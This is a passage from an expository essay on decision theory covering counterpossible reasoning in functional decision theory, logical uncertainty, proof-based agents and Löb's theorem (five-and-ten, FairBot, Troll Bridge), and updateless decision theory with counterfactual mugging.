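It is much harder to say what makes one impossible world nearer than another. There are two relevant worlds in which your function outputs "two boxes". In the first, both runs of your program are correct, so the predictor foresees that you will take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty. In the second, Monday's run goes wrong and shows "one box", so the closed box is full. FDT requires the first world to be nearer. Both machines still work in that world, but the second world matches more of what actually happened on Monday. Lewis's usual standard favours keeping the past as it was, so a causal decision theorist can accept impossible worlds and still take both boxes.

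Soares saw this problem before he and Yudkowsky named their theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), he and Benja Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would violate by giving an output it doesn't give, and how the violation would affect other algorithms. They aren't sure these questions are meaningful.

Kocurek is more hopeful. He doubts that one ordering of impossible worlds suits every purpose, and suggests choosing orderings for particular applications. Artificial agents might learn which orderings give them the most utility in typical situations. But someone has to decide how to score the agents while they learn. Agents scored on average winnings among all players will learn to treat the box's contents as depending on their output, while agents scored on winnings among players whose boxes have the same contents will learn to treat the contents as independent of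 it. The answer to the dispute over "Why ain'cha rich?" would then determine which impossible world is nearest, rather than nearness determining the answer.

Kocurek also describes a method that does without impossible worlds. Someone who says "If Pluto were still a planet, there would be nine" is probably imagining a different use of the word "planet", not a different solar system. He suggests that we can understand counterpossibles in a similar way, by looking for alternative interpretations of the "if" clause that make it true and checking whether the rest is then true as well. But reinterpreting a word doesn't change what is in the box. To get FDT's answer, the agent must combine the new interpretation with a world in which the box is empty, and she needs a reason for choosing that world. Kocurek admits that context has to determine which combinations are reasonable, and that to this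 extent the problem "lingers".

### The example of unproved theorems

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. The conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by two. No one has proved or refuted it, but either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. Mathematicians can still reason about both without drawing absurd conclusions, such as that the moon is made of cheese. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction would change if her function had a different output. People already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

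The history of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that supposing something impossible can lead to a specific and useful result. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that if the theorem was false, there would be an elliptic curve without a property called modularity. Andrew Wiles then showed that all curves of the relevant kind are modular, which proved the theorem and meant that Ribet's supposition was impossible. You can reason about your program in much the same way. Without knowing its output, you can prove that if it outputs "two boxes" on Friday, it output "two boxes" on Monday.

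But this kind of reasoning is easiest while the answer is unknown. Now that Wiles has proved the theorem, we can also prove that if it is false, every elliptic curve is modular, because anything follows from the denial of a proven theorem. Mathematicians still find Ribet's conditional more informative, but logic alone doesn't explain why.

The same change happens to an agent who works out what she will do. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, "What will happen if I choose both boxes?" and "What would have happened if I had chosen both?" are mathematically the same question. Unproved theorems are a good model for asking it only before the agent knows her output, but FDT requires her to keep asking it even when she is almost certain that she will take one box.

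### Supposing that you were a different agent

An agent could replace the impossible supposition with Schwarz's contingent one, that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes.

Kocurek explains the difference by distinguishing two readings of "my decision algorithm". The phrase can mean whichever algorithm you would have had, or it can name the one you actually have. On the first reading, your decision algorithm could have output "two boxes", because you could have had a different algorithm. Similarly, the number of planets is eight but could have been nine, even though eight itself could not have been nine.

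Kocurek thinks this reading is enough to give FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. It also suits people, who rarely know what function they compute. The impossible reading matters only for an agent who is certain which function she computes and holds that fixed while supposing different outputs. A person might reach this state after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming completely convinced of a decision theory. An artificial agent might reach it by reading its own source code, and Kocurek notes that FDT was originally developed with such agents in mind.

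Holding the function fixed also conflicts with a principle Nolan discusses, that every possible world is nearer to the actual world than any impossible one. Suppose that your algorithm, whatever it is, had output "two boxes". In some possible worlds you have a different algorithm, and it does output "two boxes". By the principle, you should consider those worlds before any in which your actual function has an impossible value.

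The contingent supposition must specify when you became a two-boxer. If you had been one since before Monday, the predictor would have copied a two-boxing program and left the box empty. If you had become one on Wednesday, she would already have copied your old one-boxing program, and the box would be full. A causal decision theorist will suppose the later change because it alters less of the past.

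An early enough change gives FDT's answer, but mainly for causal reasons, since your program existed before the prediction and the predictor copied it. If she had only scanned your brain for signs of greed, without computing anything you compute, her prediction would still depend in the same way on what kind of agent you were. Schwarz's substitute makes the supposition easier to understand but shared computation less important.

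Timing also matters for the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares reject, in which an agent works out how well she would do with each of several other decision functions and then does what the best one would do. They object that she would still have to suppose a different output for her actual function. This is correct if we imagine her switching functions after Monday, when the predictor already has a copy of the old one, but wrong if we imagine that she had the other function all along.

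### Forgetting what you will do

Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, starts from what an agent knows rather than what functions could have done. If you knew every detail of yourself and your surroundings, only one choice would be consistent with your knowledge, and you would have nothing to decide. Chris_Leong therefore proposes setting aside some of what you know, above all anything that reveals your choice, until more than one consistent story remains. In one story, someone takes a single box and gets $1 million, and in another, someone takes both and gets $1,000. The person who takes both has a function similar to yours that outputs "two boxes", rather than your function with an impossible output, and the predictor ran that similar function too.

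Leong illustrates the role of knowledge with two people who each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if told either "the other person will choose A" or "the other person will choose the same as you". Suppose one hears the first statement and the other hears the second. The first person will treat the other's choice as fixed, while the second will treat it as tied to her own. Both statements are true, so the difference comes from what each person was told.

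An agent can easily forget too much. In another of Leong's examples, she faces a further choice after the boxes, between $1,000 and $2,000 if she took one box, or between nothing and $10 million if she took both. If she forgets everything about how she decides, she no longer knows that she would choose the $10 million, so she can't tell what taking both boxes is worth. Leong solves this by evaluating the choices together as a single plan.

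A more serious gap concerns which parts of the world should change with the function. Leong says the replacement must resemble your function in ways he hasn't yet specified, and that you should substitute it in every process "subjunctively linked" to yours. This makes each story consistent, but it assumes the links the method was supposed to explain.

The proposals differ further if the predictor wrote her own program that happens to compute your function, instead of copying you. The table shows what the closed box would have held under each proposal if you had taken both boxes.

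| What you suppose | She copied your program | She wrote her own |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible output, on the standard theory | Every answer is true | Every answer is true |
| An impossible output, in the nearest impossible world | Nothing, if correct computation matters most; $1,000,000, if the past does | The same |
| An output that you have not yet worked out | Nothing | Nothing |
| That you were a different kind of agent, or had a different function, before Monday | Nothing | $1,000,000 |
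| That you became one, or acquired one, after Monday | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A similar function in every linked process | Nothing | Nothing, if you count her program as linked |

### Whether the theory gives any advice

MacAskill concluded in 2019 that, without an account of these conditionals, FDT was a "promissory note" and not yet a decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* made the charge more forcefully in 2026. It argues that every verdict of FDT depends on how one mathematical function would differ if another did, so the theory has no verdicts if there is no fact about that.

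One repair is to consider only what you would expect if you learned your algorithm's output. This avoids impossible worlds but brings back correlations with things like genes. A defender might therefore count only what you would learn about other algorithms. The essay responds with a new version of the smoking lesion, in which an algorithm checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Refraining is now evidence about what another algorithm did, so under the repaired theory you should not smoke. The natural reply is that this algorithm would have done the same whatever your function's output was. That seems right, but it uses the kind of conditional that the repair was supposed to replace.

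The essay also describes a paradox. Someone psychologically identical to you until now defects against you in a prisoner's dilemma. Since he defects, it seems that you should too. But if you defect, you are running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. And if you cooperate, your algorithms must differ, so you should defect. The paradox depends on letting your present choice determine whether the algorithms are the same, and it disappears if the programs and their inputs determine this beforehand. Either he runs your program, and supposing that it outputs "cooperate" means supposing that he cooperates too, or he doesn't, and his defection is no guide to your choice.

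FDT and CDT both lack a complete theory, but that doesn't show that either has no content. For an exact copy, FDT's advice follows once you decide to hold fixed that both machines run the same program correctly. A causal decision theorist can reject that decision, but it is clear enough to act on. If the predictor's program only resembles yours, there may be no obvious fact to hold fixed. Two defenders of FDT could then agree about every line of both programs and still disagree about what is in the box.

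## Reasoning about a decision one has not yet reached

An agent may be able to avoid supposing anything impossible by doing all her reasoning before she knows her decision function's output. Until she finishes deliberating, either output is possible for all she knows, just as an unproved conjecture could turn out to be true or false. She therefore never has to describe a world in which a mathematical truth is false.

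### What probability theory leaves out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that mathematics or logic settles but that you haven't yet worked out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate it with a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, you could work out the output by thinking, though it would take a long time. Your uncertainty is of a different kind if the input depended on a coin toss you didn't see, because no amount of thinking will tell you how the coin landed.

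Ordinary probability theory can represent your uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. In standard logic every claim implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and you must be at least as confident that it is a 7 as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, you must assign probability zero to its being a 7. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

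An agent who knows her program and its input faces the same difficulty. If they imply that she will take one box, the laws of probability require her to be certain of it, and EDT again has trouble with acts that have probability zero. She could apply this requirement only to implications she has already proved, as several writers have proposed since the 1960s, but this doesn't tell her what to believe before she finds a proof.

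### Acting on proofs

One response uses proofs instead of probabilities. The agent is a program that has its own source code and a complete description of its situation, both written in the language of a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers. For each act *a* and each possible payoff *u*, it searches for a proof of "if I do *a*, the payoff is *u*". It then takes the act for which it has proved the highest payoff.

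Suppose Newcomb's predictor ran a copy of this program. The agent can prove that both runs have the same output, even though it doesn't yet know what the output is. It can therefore prove that the payoff is $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one box. It would do the same if the predictor had translated the program into another language, as long as the agent could prove the translation correct. This reasoning doesn't require a graph of logical dependence or a measure of how similar the two programs are.

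The "if" in these proofs is weaker than the "if" of ordinary English. In the logic of PA, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If the agent isn't going to take both boxes, then "if I take both boxes, the payoff is $10 million" is true. This causes no problem as long as the agent can't prove which act it will reject, but some proof-based agents can prove this.

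### Taking five dollars instead of ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, and gets whichever it takes. Suppose the agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 would yield one payoff and taking the $10 would yield a lower one. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof, and the $10 otherwise. This rule leads the agent to take the $5, even though it seems a sensible way to choose.

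The argument uses a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955: if PA can prove "if there is a proof in PA of S, then S" for a sentence S, then PA can prove S. This is surprising because the conditional seems to mean only that S is true if PA proves it, yet PA can prove the conditional only when it can also prove S.

Let S be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

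1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent will find it and, since S ranks the $5 above the $10, will take the $5.
2. It will then get $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It won't take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if there is a proof of S, then S is true. PA can carry out this reasoning about the agent's program, so it can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S".
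5. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(A real program must stop searching at some point, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the limit must be high enough.)

Everything the agent proves is true, including the conditional that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That conditional is true because the agent never takes the $10. Jessica Taylor's 2020 essay *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* discusses such conditionals as "spurious counterfactuals" and describes the agent's certainty about its own act as self-fulfilling. Evidential decision theory had a similar problem with an agent who was certain she would take $1 rather than $100, but that example assumed her certainty, whereas this agent's own method of choosing produces it.

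An agent that collects all the proofs it can find and then chooses the act with the highest payoff avoids this trap, because it also finds the proof that taking the $10 pays $10. A more general repair is to have the agent check, before it compares payoffs, whether it can prove that it won't take some act. If it can, it takes that act at once. This is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

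With this rule, a proof of S no longer leads the agent to take the $5. S implies that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10, while the set-up implies that it gets $10 if it does. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10. So if the agent found a proof of S, it could prove that it won't take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10. If PA proves only truths, the agent will never find a proof that it rejects an act, because it would respond by taking that act, which would make the proof's conclusion false.

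The chicken rule works by keeping the agent ignorant of its decision until it acts. Chris_Leong sees such rules as tricks that let an agent act as though it had forgotten something it still knows, and would rather have the agent actually forget. An agent that remembers that it maximises its payoff can only take the $10, so it has nothing to decide. If it remembers only that it takes the $5 with some probability *p*, it can compare every value of *p* and find that zero is best. But someone must choose what the agent forgets, a judgement the chicken rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

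### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers a single round of the dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had each described a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot by defecting while it cooperates. But its cooperation is fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect.

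A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it will do. But if the opponent does the same, each must simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, which searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, which seems to allow them both to cooperate or both to defect. Suppose that different people wrote the two programs, in different languages.

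1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Then there is also a proof for each one separately.
2. Each program finds the proof about the other, so both cooperate.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it can prove "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove that both cooperate. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and cooperates.

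The two programs cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. If each instead defected exactly when it could prove that the other would defect, the same argument would show that both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and take the extra money. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which applies FairBot's test but cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof uses a slightly stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot would defect against a program that always defects requires knowing that PA contains no false proof that the program cooperates, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

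| | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Exploiting an unconditional cooperator may seem mean. Barasz and colleagues reply with a joke about the common cold. A cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost never does. You could describe this as cooperation, yet nobody thinks you should repay the virus by infecting your friends.

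FairBot and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other, although they don't compute the same function, since they treat an unconditional cooperator differently. So two programs can be guaranteed to cooperate without sharing code or a decision function, as long as each can prove enough about the other. Two FairBots can even use different formal systems, provided both systems can prove every theorem of some common system that is strong enough for the argument.

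The original proofs allowed the programs to search without limit. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, and showed that two such FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem as part of an argument that a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by switching programs.

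Barasz and colleagues don't claim their result shows that rational agents will cooperate in ordinary prisoner's dilemmas. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. No program is best against every opponent, because an opponent could cooperate with every program except that one.

The theorem also doesn't show that a player who is already in the game has a reason to cooperate. FairBot follows a rule and doesn't compare what it would get by cooperating with what it would get by defecting. The people who might compare payoffs are those who choose which program to enter. FairBot is a good program for them to enter, and even a causal decision theorist could choose it, because the opponent will read its code and her choice can therefore cause the opponent to cooperate.

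### Betting on unproved claims

An agent that acts only on proofs can't make a decision when it has good evidence but no proof. To do so, it needs probabilities for claims it hasn't proved, and a standard for judging those probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard based on an imaginary stock market.

The market sells a share for every sentence, which pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 50 cents represents a credence of one half. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell. The prices meet the "logical induction criterion" if no trader whose strategy is quick to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

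Many sensible features of belief follow from this criterion. If a claim and its negation together cost less than a dollar day after day, a trader can keep buying both and profit whichever is true, so the two prices must eventually add up to about a dollar. If no quick method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents, or traders could profit by betting on the long-run frequency. Prices also come to reflect patterns among the outputs of programs, often long before anyone could run the programs.

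Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It is far too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run. But it shows that a computable reasoner can have orderly beliefs about mathematics without knowing every theorem.

Such beliefs could tell an agent what to expect from each act. Suppose it faces its copy in the twin's dilemma and, before it has finished deliberating, has these credences:

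| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.297 | 0.003 |
| Agent defects | 0.007 | 0.693 |

The agent thinks it will probably defect, with credence 0.7. Its credence that the copy cooperates is 0.297 ÷ 0.3 = 0.99 conditional on its own cooperation, and 0.007 ÷ 0.7 = 0.01 conditional on its own defection. By the evidential formula, cooperating is worth $990,000 and defecting $11,000, so the agent should cooperate. Because it gives both options positive probability, the calculation never divides by zero or assumes anything the agent knows to be impossible.

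The calculation is reliable only if the conditional credences are. The agent's credence that its copy defects if it defects is the price of "I defect and the copy defects" divided by the price of "I defect". If the agent always cooperates, shares in both turn out to be worthless, so their prices fall towards zero and no trader can profit by correcting the ratio. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that they have no guarantee of reasonable beliefs conditional on a statement that the deductive process refutes. Early on, the ratio can also exceed 100%. In one of their examples, "A and B" costs 12 cents while A alone costs 1 cent, which would make the probability of B given A 1,200%, so they cap it at 100%.

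An agent that wrongly expects a bad result from taking the $10 may never take it, and so never find out that it was wrong. Designers of learning programs usually deal with this by making the program occasionally try each act at random. But these experiments can mislead an agent about its copy. Suppose the agent and its copy cooperate by default, and each tosses its own coin to decide when to experiment. When the agent's coin makes it defect, the copy will usually still cooperate, and the agent gets $1,001,000. After enough rounds, the agent will conclude that defecting earns more than cooperating. If both use the same list of random numbers, they experiment together, and the agent learns that defecting earns only $1,000. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether an experiment changes the output they share or only what happens in one room. The evidential and functional theories disagreed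 about the same question in the cosmic ray case.

### Troll Bridge

Both the chicken rule and random experiments make an agent do something for a reason other than its expected payoff. The Troll Bridge problem shows how this can go wrong. Abram Demski has written about the problem, and its main results are Sam Eisenstat's. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying put is worth 0.

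In the simplest version, the agent acts on proofs in PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the bridge is safe. The agent collects every proof it can find and takes the act with the highest proved payoff, a method that got it the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. Yet here the agent can prove that crossing would destroy the bridge.

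1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. It crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays more than staying put.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing. It can also confirm, by following the agent's program, that the agent crosses. So PA proves a contradiction, which means that it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
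5. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to an explosion. PA can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion.

The agent finds this proof and doesn't cross. It is certain that the bridge would explode if it did, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Refusing out of caution would have been understandable, since PA can't prove its own consistency.

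An agent that reasons with probabilities can still fail to weigh a small risk of an explosion against the benefit of crossing. Suppose it is certain of whatever it can prove and follows a form of the chicken rule, so that it crosses if its credence that it will cross is zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent concludes by a similar argument that crossing leads to an explosion. Because it regards the explosion as certain, it stays put even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion and gain 10 by crossing safely.

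Experience does not help either. If a logical inductor experiments at random and the troll punishes random crossings, the inductor may cross for a long time and collect 10 nearly every time, but it stops crossing once it finds the proof.

To find out whether a move is mad, a chess player has to work out what would follow from it. If she assumes from the start that only a mad player would make the move, and that a mad player would ruin the rest of the game, she will reject good moves merely because she doesn't expect to make them. Defending the agent's choice to stay put on the grounds that it would have to be unsound to cross makes the same mistake.

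The argument fails for some agents that don't become certain of a statement as soon as they prove it. But if such an agent were changed to trust its proofs immediately, its beliefs would become more accurate but its decisions would become worse. In some versions, dropping the chicken rule would also remove the troll's reason for blowing up the bridge, but the misleading proofs of the five-and-ten problem could then return.

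### A different program instead of a different output

Taylor offers two ways to do without impossible outputs. The first, "counterfactual nonrealism", denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if you had acted differently. While you deliberate, you don't know what you will do, and you can use whatever conditionals you can establish. Once you know your program's output, every conditional about the act you rejected is trivially true. This makes it hard for anyone else to judge your decision, because an observer who has already run your program knows that you could have done only one thing and can't use the conditionals that guided you.

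Taylor came to prefer the second alternative, "policy-dependent source code". Imagine a robot that reads its own program, A, and then does X. Later it wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. Program A can't output Y on that input, so a robot that did Y would have had a different program, perhaps B, and would have read B instead. Its programmers would have written B, and something earlier would have led them to write it. This supposition requires a different past, but it is consistent. A proof that program A outputs X doesn't prevent the robot from considering Y, since if it did Y it wouldn't be running A. Taylor concludes that the robot doesn't need the chicken rule.

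This resembles Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should suppose she is a different kind of agent, and it leaves a similar question open, namely which of the many programs that would output Y to consider. Demski raises this problem in the comments on Taylor's essay. Suppose a robot has repeatedly chosen between left and right, and has always received 10 for going left and 5 for going right. To consider going right, it must imagine a program that goes right despite this record. Such programs may be most likely to exist in worlds very unlike ours, where going right yields 100. The robot might then go right, although all its observations favor going left.

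Taylor agrees that this is a problem, but she thinks the alternative is stranger. A robot that goes right is more likely to have different goals, or not to maximise anything, than to be a perfect maximiser for which going right turned out to be best. She also says her proposal isn't fully worked out and will probably have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat what you do as showing what sort of agent you are.

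Demski would keep the program fixed and change how the agent forms conditional beliefs. If those beliefs are basic rather than calculated as ratios of other probabilities, an agent can have sensible beliefs about an act it is certain to reject. He claims that a procedure like EDT could then handle both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. The change would let the agent reject the troll argument, but the proposal also needs an account of which basic beliefs are sensible.

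### Evidence or dependence

Like EDT, all of these methods except policy-dependent source code evaluate an act by adding "I do this" to what the agent believes and seeing what follows. Logical uncertainty improves on the usual version of EDT by explaining how an agent who knows her own program can still learn something by supposing that she acts.

Requiring proofs also limits which evidence an agent acts on. An agent that acts only on proofs will ignore a gene that is merely common among smokers, because "I smoke" doesn't imply that it has the gene. It will take account of its copy, because the copy's act follows from its own. In these cases the agent does what functional decision theory recommends, without needing a graph.

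But something can follow from an act without depending on it. When the agent supposes that it crosses the bridge, it infers that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Nobody thinks the consistency of arithmetic is up to the agent, and a defender of FDT would not draw an arrow to it from the agent's decision function. The agent is reasoning from an act back to a defect that would explain it, as when someone infers the lesion from smoking. The agent's inference about its copy has the same logical form, so that form can't show that the copy's act is up to the agent.

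The result is therefore a refined kind of evidence. It supports cooperating with a copy if evidence is enough to give a reason. The control argument also needs the premise that your decision settles what your function outputs wherever anyone computes it, and the result doesn't establish that.

Shared computation gives an agent a reason that, unlike most reasons, can disappear once she knows what she will do. If you decide to take an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is still a reason to take it once you know that you will. But once an agent has proved that she will cooperate, "if I defect, my copy defects" and "if I defect, my copy cooperates" are both trivially true, because she will not defect, and neither favours cooperating. To keep her reason, she must either choose as if she hadn't yet found the proof, or hold that her copy's act depends on hers whether or not she knows what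 she will do.

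## Choosing policies instead of acts

Updateless decision theory (UDT) takes the idea of choosing as if you hadn't yet found a proof and extends it to everything an agent observes. The agent identifies the policy (a complete plan for responding to each possible observation) that had the highest expected value before she observed anything, and then follows it.

### Dai's proposal

Wei Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagines a decision algorithm S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. Its choice affects every program that runs S on X. It also affects any program that runs a different algorithm whose output must be the same as S's, or must start with the same bit. Dai calls these effects the logical consequences of the choice. He treats the physical universe as a program with S running inside it, so S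 should return the output that leads to the best course of events in that program.

The algorithm may not know which program the universe is, so Dai gives it a probability for each candidate. It also needs beliefs about what each output would lead to. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies them, and left open how it would work. (Logical induction was a later attempt at part of this problem.)

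When the algorithm receives X, it keeps even the candidate universes that X rules out. In most of them its response to X makes no difference, so they cancel out when it compares outputs. But such a universe still affects the comparison if the response to X matters there, for example because it contains a predictor of what S would do on seeing X.

Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately. This causes trouble when copies have to do different things. Suppose one copy sees "1", another sees "2", and each gets $10 if one picks A and the other picks B. Neither copy can settle who should pick what by considering only its own input. In 2010 Dai therefore had the algorithm choose a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a mapping *f* as

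EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

where the sum covers every way E that the world might go, and M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements *f*. She finds the best mapping before any input arrives, and afterwards only has to look up her response.

Such an agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy can specify different acts for different observations. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has found, by tasting both, that she prefers hummus. If she goes by her earlier beliefs, it seems she should order avocado. Abram Demski replies that the best policy by her earlier beliefs was to order whichever she turned out to like. Dai makes the same point with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, an agent must state the probability that it will be red, and is scored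 for accuracy. The best policy is to report the share of red balls among those still in the urn, as someone who updates would. Choosing a policy and updating lead to different acts only if the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it would have observed something else.

### Seeing the money

In the transparent Newcomb problem, you can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that you would take only that box if you saw the money in it. You see that the million is there.

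CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that many of his students who one-boxed in the original problem agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing here. They had been thinking about the benefits of committing to one box, and few of them were evidentialists.

UDT recommends leaving the thousand. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the two main policies are worth

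One-boxing if the second box is full, and otherwise taking both: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Always taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the person who gives up money gets nothing in return, whereas the person who leaves the thousand goes home with a million. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. On heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if it had predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. You had never heard of the game, so you could not commit yourself in advance, and you will never meet Omega again.

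Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. UDT therefore recommends paying. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT would agree to pay if asked before the toss, but would refuse when asked to pay afterward.

One commenter on Nesov's essay offers a more familiar case. Two lottery tickets remain, at $100 each, and one will win $10,000. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel they owe Bob the $100. Unlike Omega, though, Bob is a friend who might do you another favour.

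### Two ideas that can be held separately

*Another attempt to explain UDT* argues that, in the mugging, your decision logically affects both the heads case and the tails case, and that learning you are in the tails case changes nothing. You can accept either claim without the other.

An agent who follows timeless decision theory recognises logical correlation but still updates on her observations. In the counterfactual mugging, she gives heads a probability of zero once she learns that the coin landed tails, so she refuses to pay.

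Someone can also refuse to update without caring about shared computation. Suppose Omega makes its forecast by testing you for a gene that most payers have, rather than by modeling you. An evidentialist who chooses policies by her earlier beliefs would still pay, because planning to pay is evidence that she has the gene. Under UDT she should refuse to pay, because her genes don't depend on her output. A causal theorist who chooses policies by her earlier beliefs will refuse to pay whichever method Omega uses, if Omega has already made its forecast. She holds the forecast fixed, so a policy of paying costs her $50 on average.

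| | Twin's dilemma | Transparent boxes, million in view | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, with or without updating | Defects | Takes both | Refuses |
| Logical correlation, with updating | Cooperates | Takes both | Refuses |
| Evidential, without updating | Cooperates | Takes one | Pays |
| UDT | Cooperates | Takes one | Pays |

The twin's dilemma is therefore no argument for refusing to update, since neither twin observes anything relevant before choosing.

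A symmetric version of the mugging supports paying attention to logical correlation, but not giving weight to a case you know didn't happen. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay gain $9,900 whatever happens, and people who refuse gain nothing. An agent who updates on the coin's result can also pay. Her answers to heads and to tails come from the same reasoning, so if she pays on tails, she can conclude that she would have paid on heads.

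### A coin that could only land one way

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it been even. Before you calculate the digit, the policy of paying still seems to be worth $4,950. But if the digit is even, Omega could never have given you anything.

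*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying anyway. Suppose an AI can't calculate the digit and has to write a program to play the game for it. The program will have enough computing power to calculate the digit, so the AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if Omega asks. This amounts to choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and the AI should take it. The program will then pay even if the digit's evenness is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI wants its program to act this way, consistency seems to require the AI to do the same, and never let a calculation change the probabilities it started with.

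A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the game is not well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would have done after verifying that it was even, which no correct verification could show. Omega could simulate you and deceive the simulation about the arithmetic. But if the simulation can check the digit correctly, you can do better than always paying. You can pay only when your own calculation shows that the digit is odd, because Omega asks for money in that case only inside its simulation. This policy wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses nothing if it is even, so its expected value is $5,000 before you know the digit. The case for disregarding your own arithmetic therefore depends on either giving the simulation false beliefs about π or supposing that a correct calculation had an impossible result.

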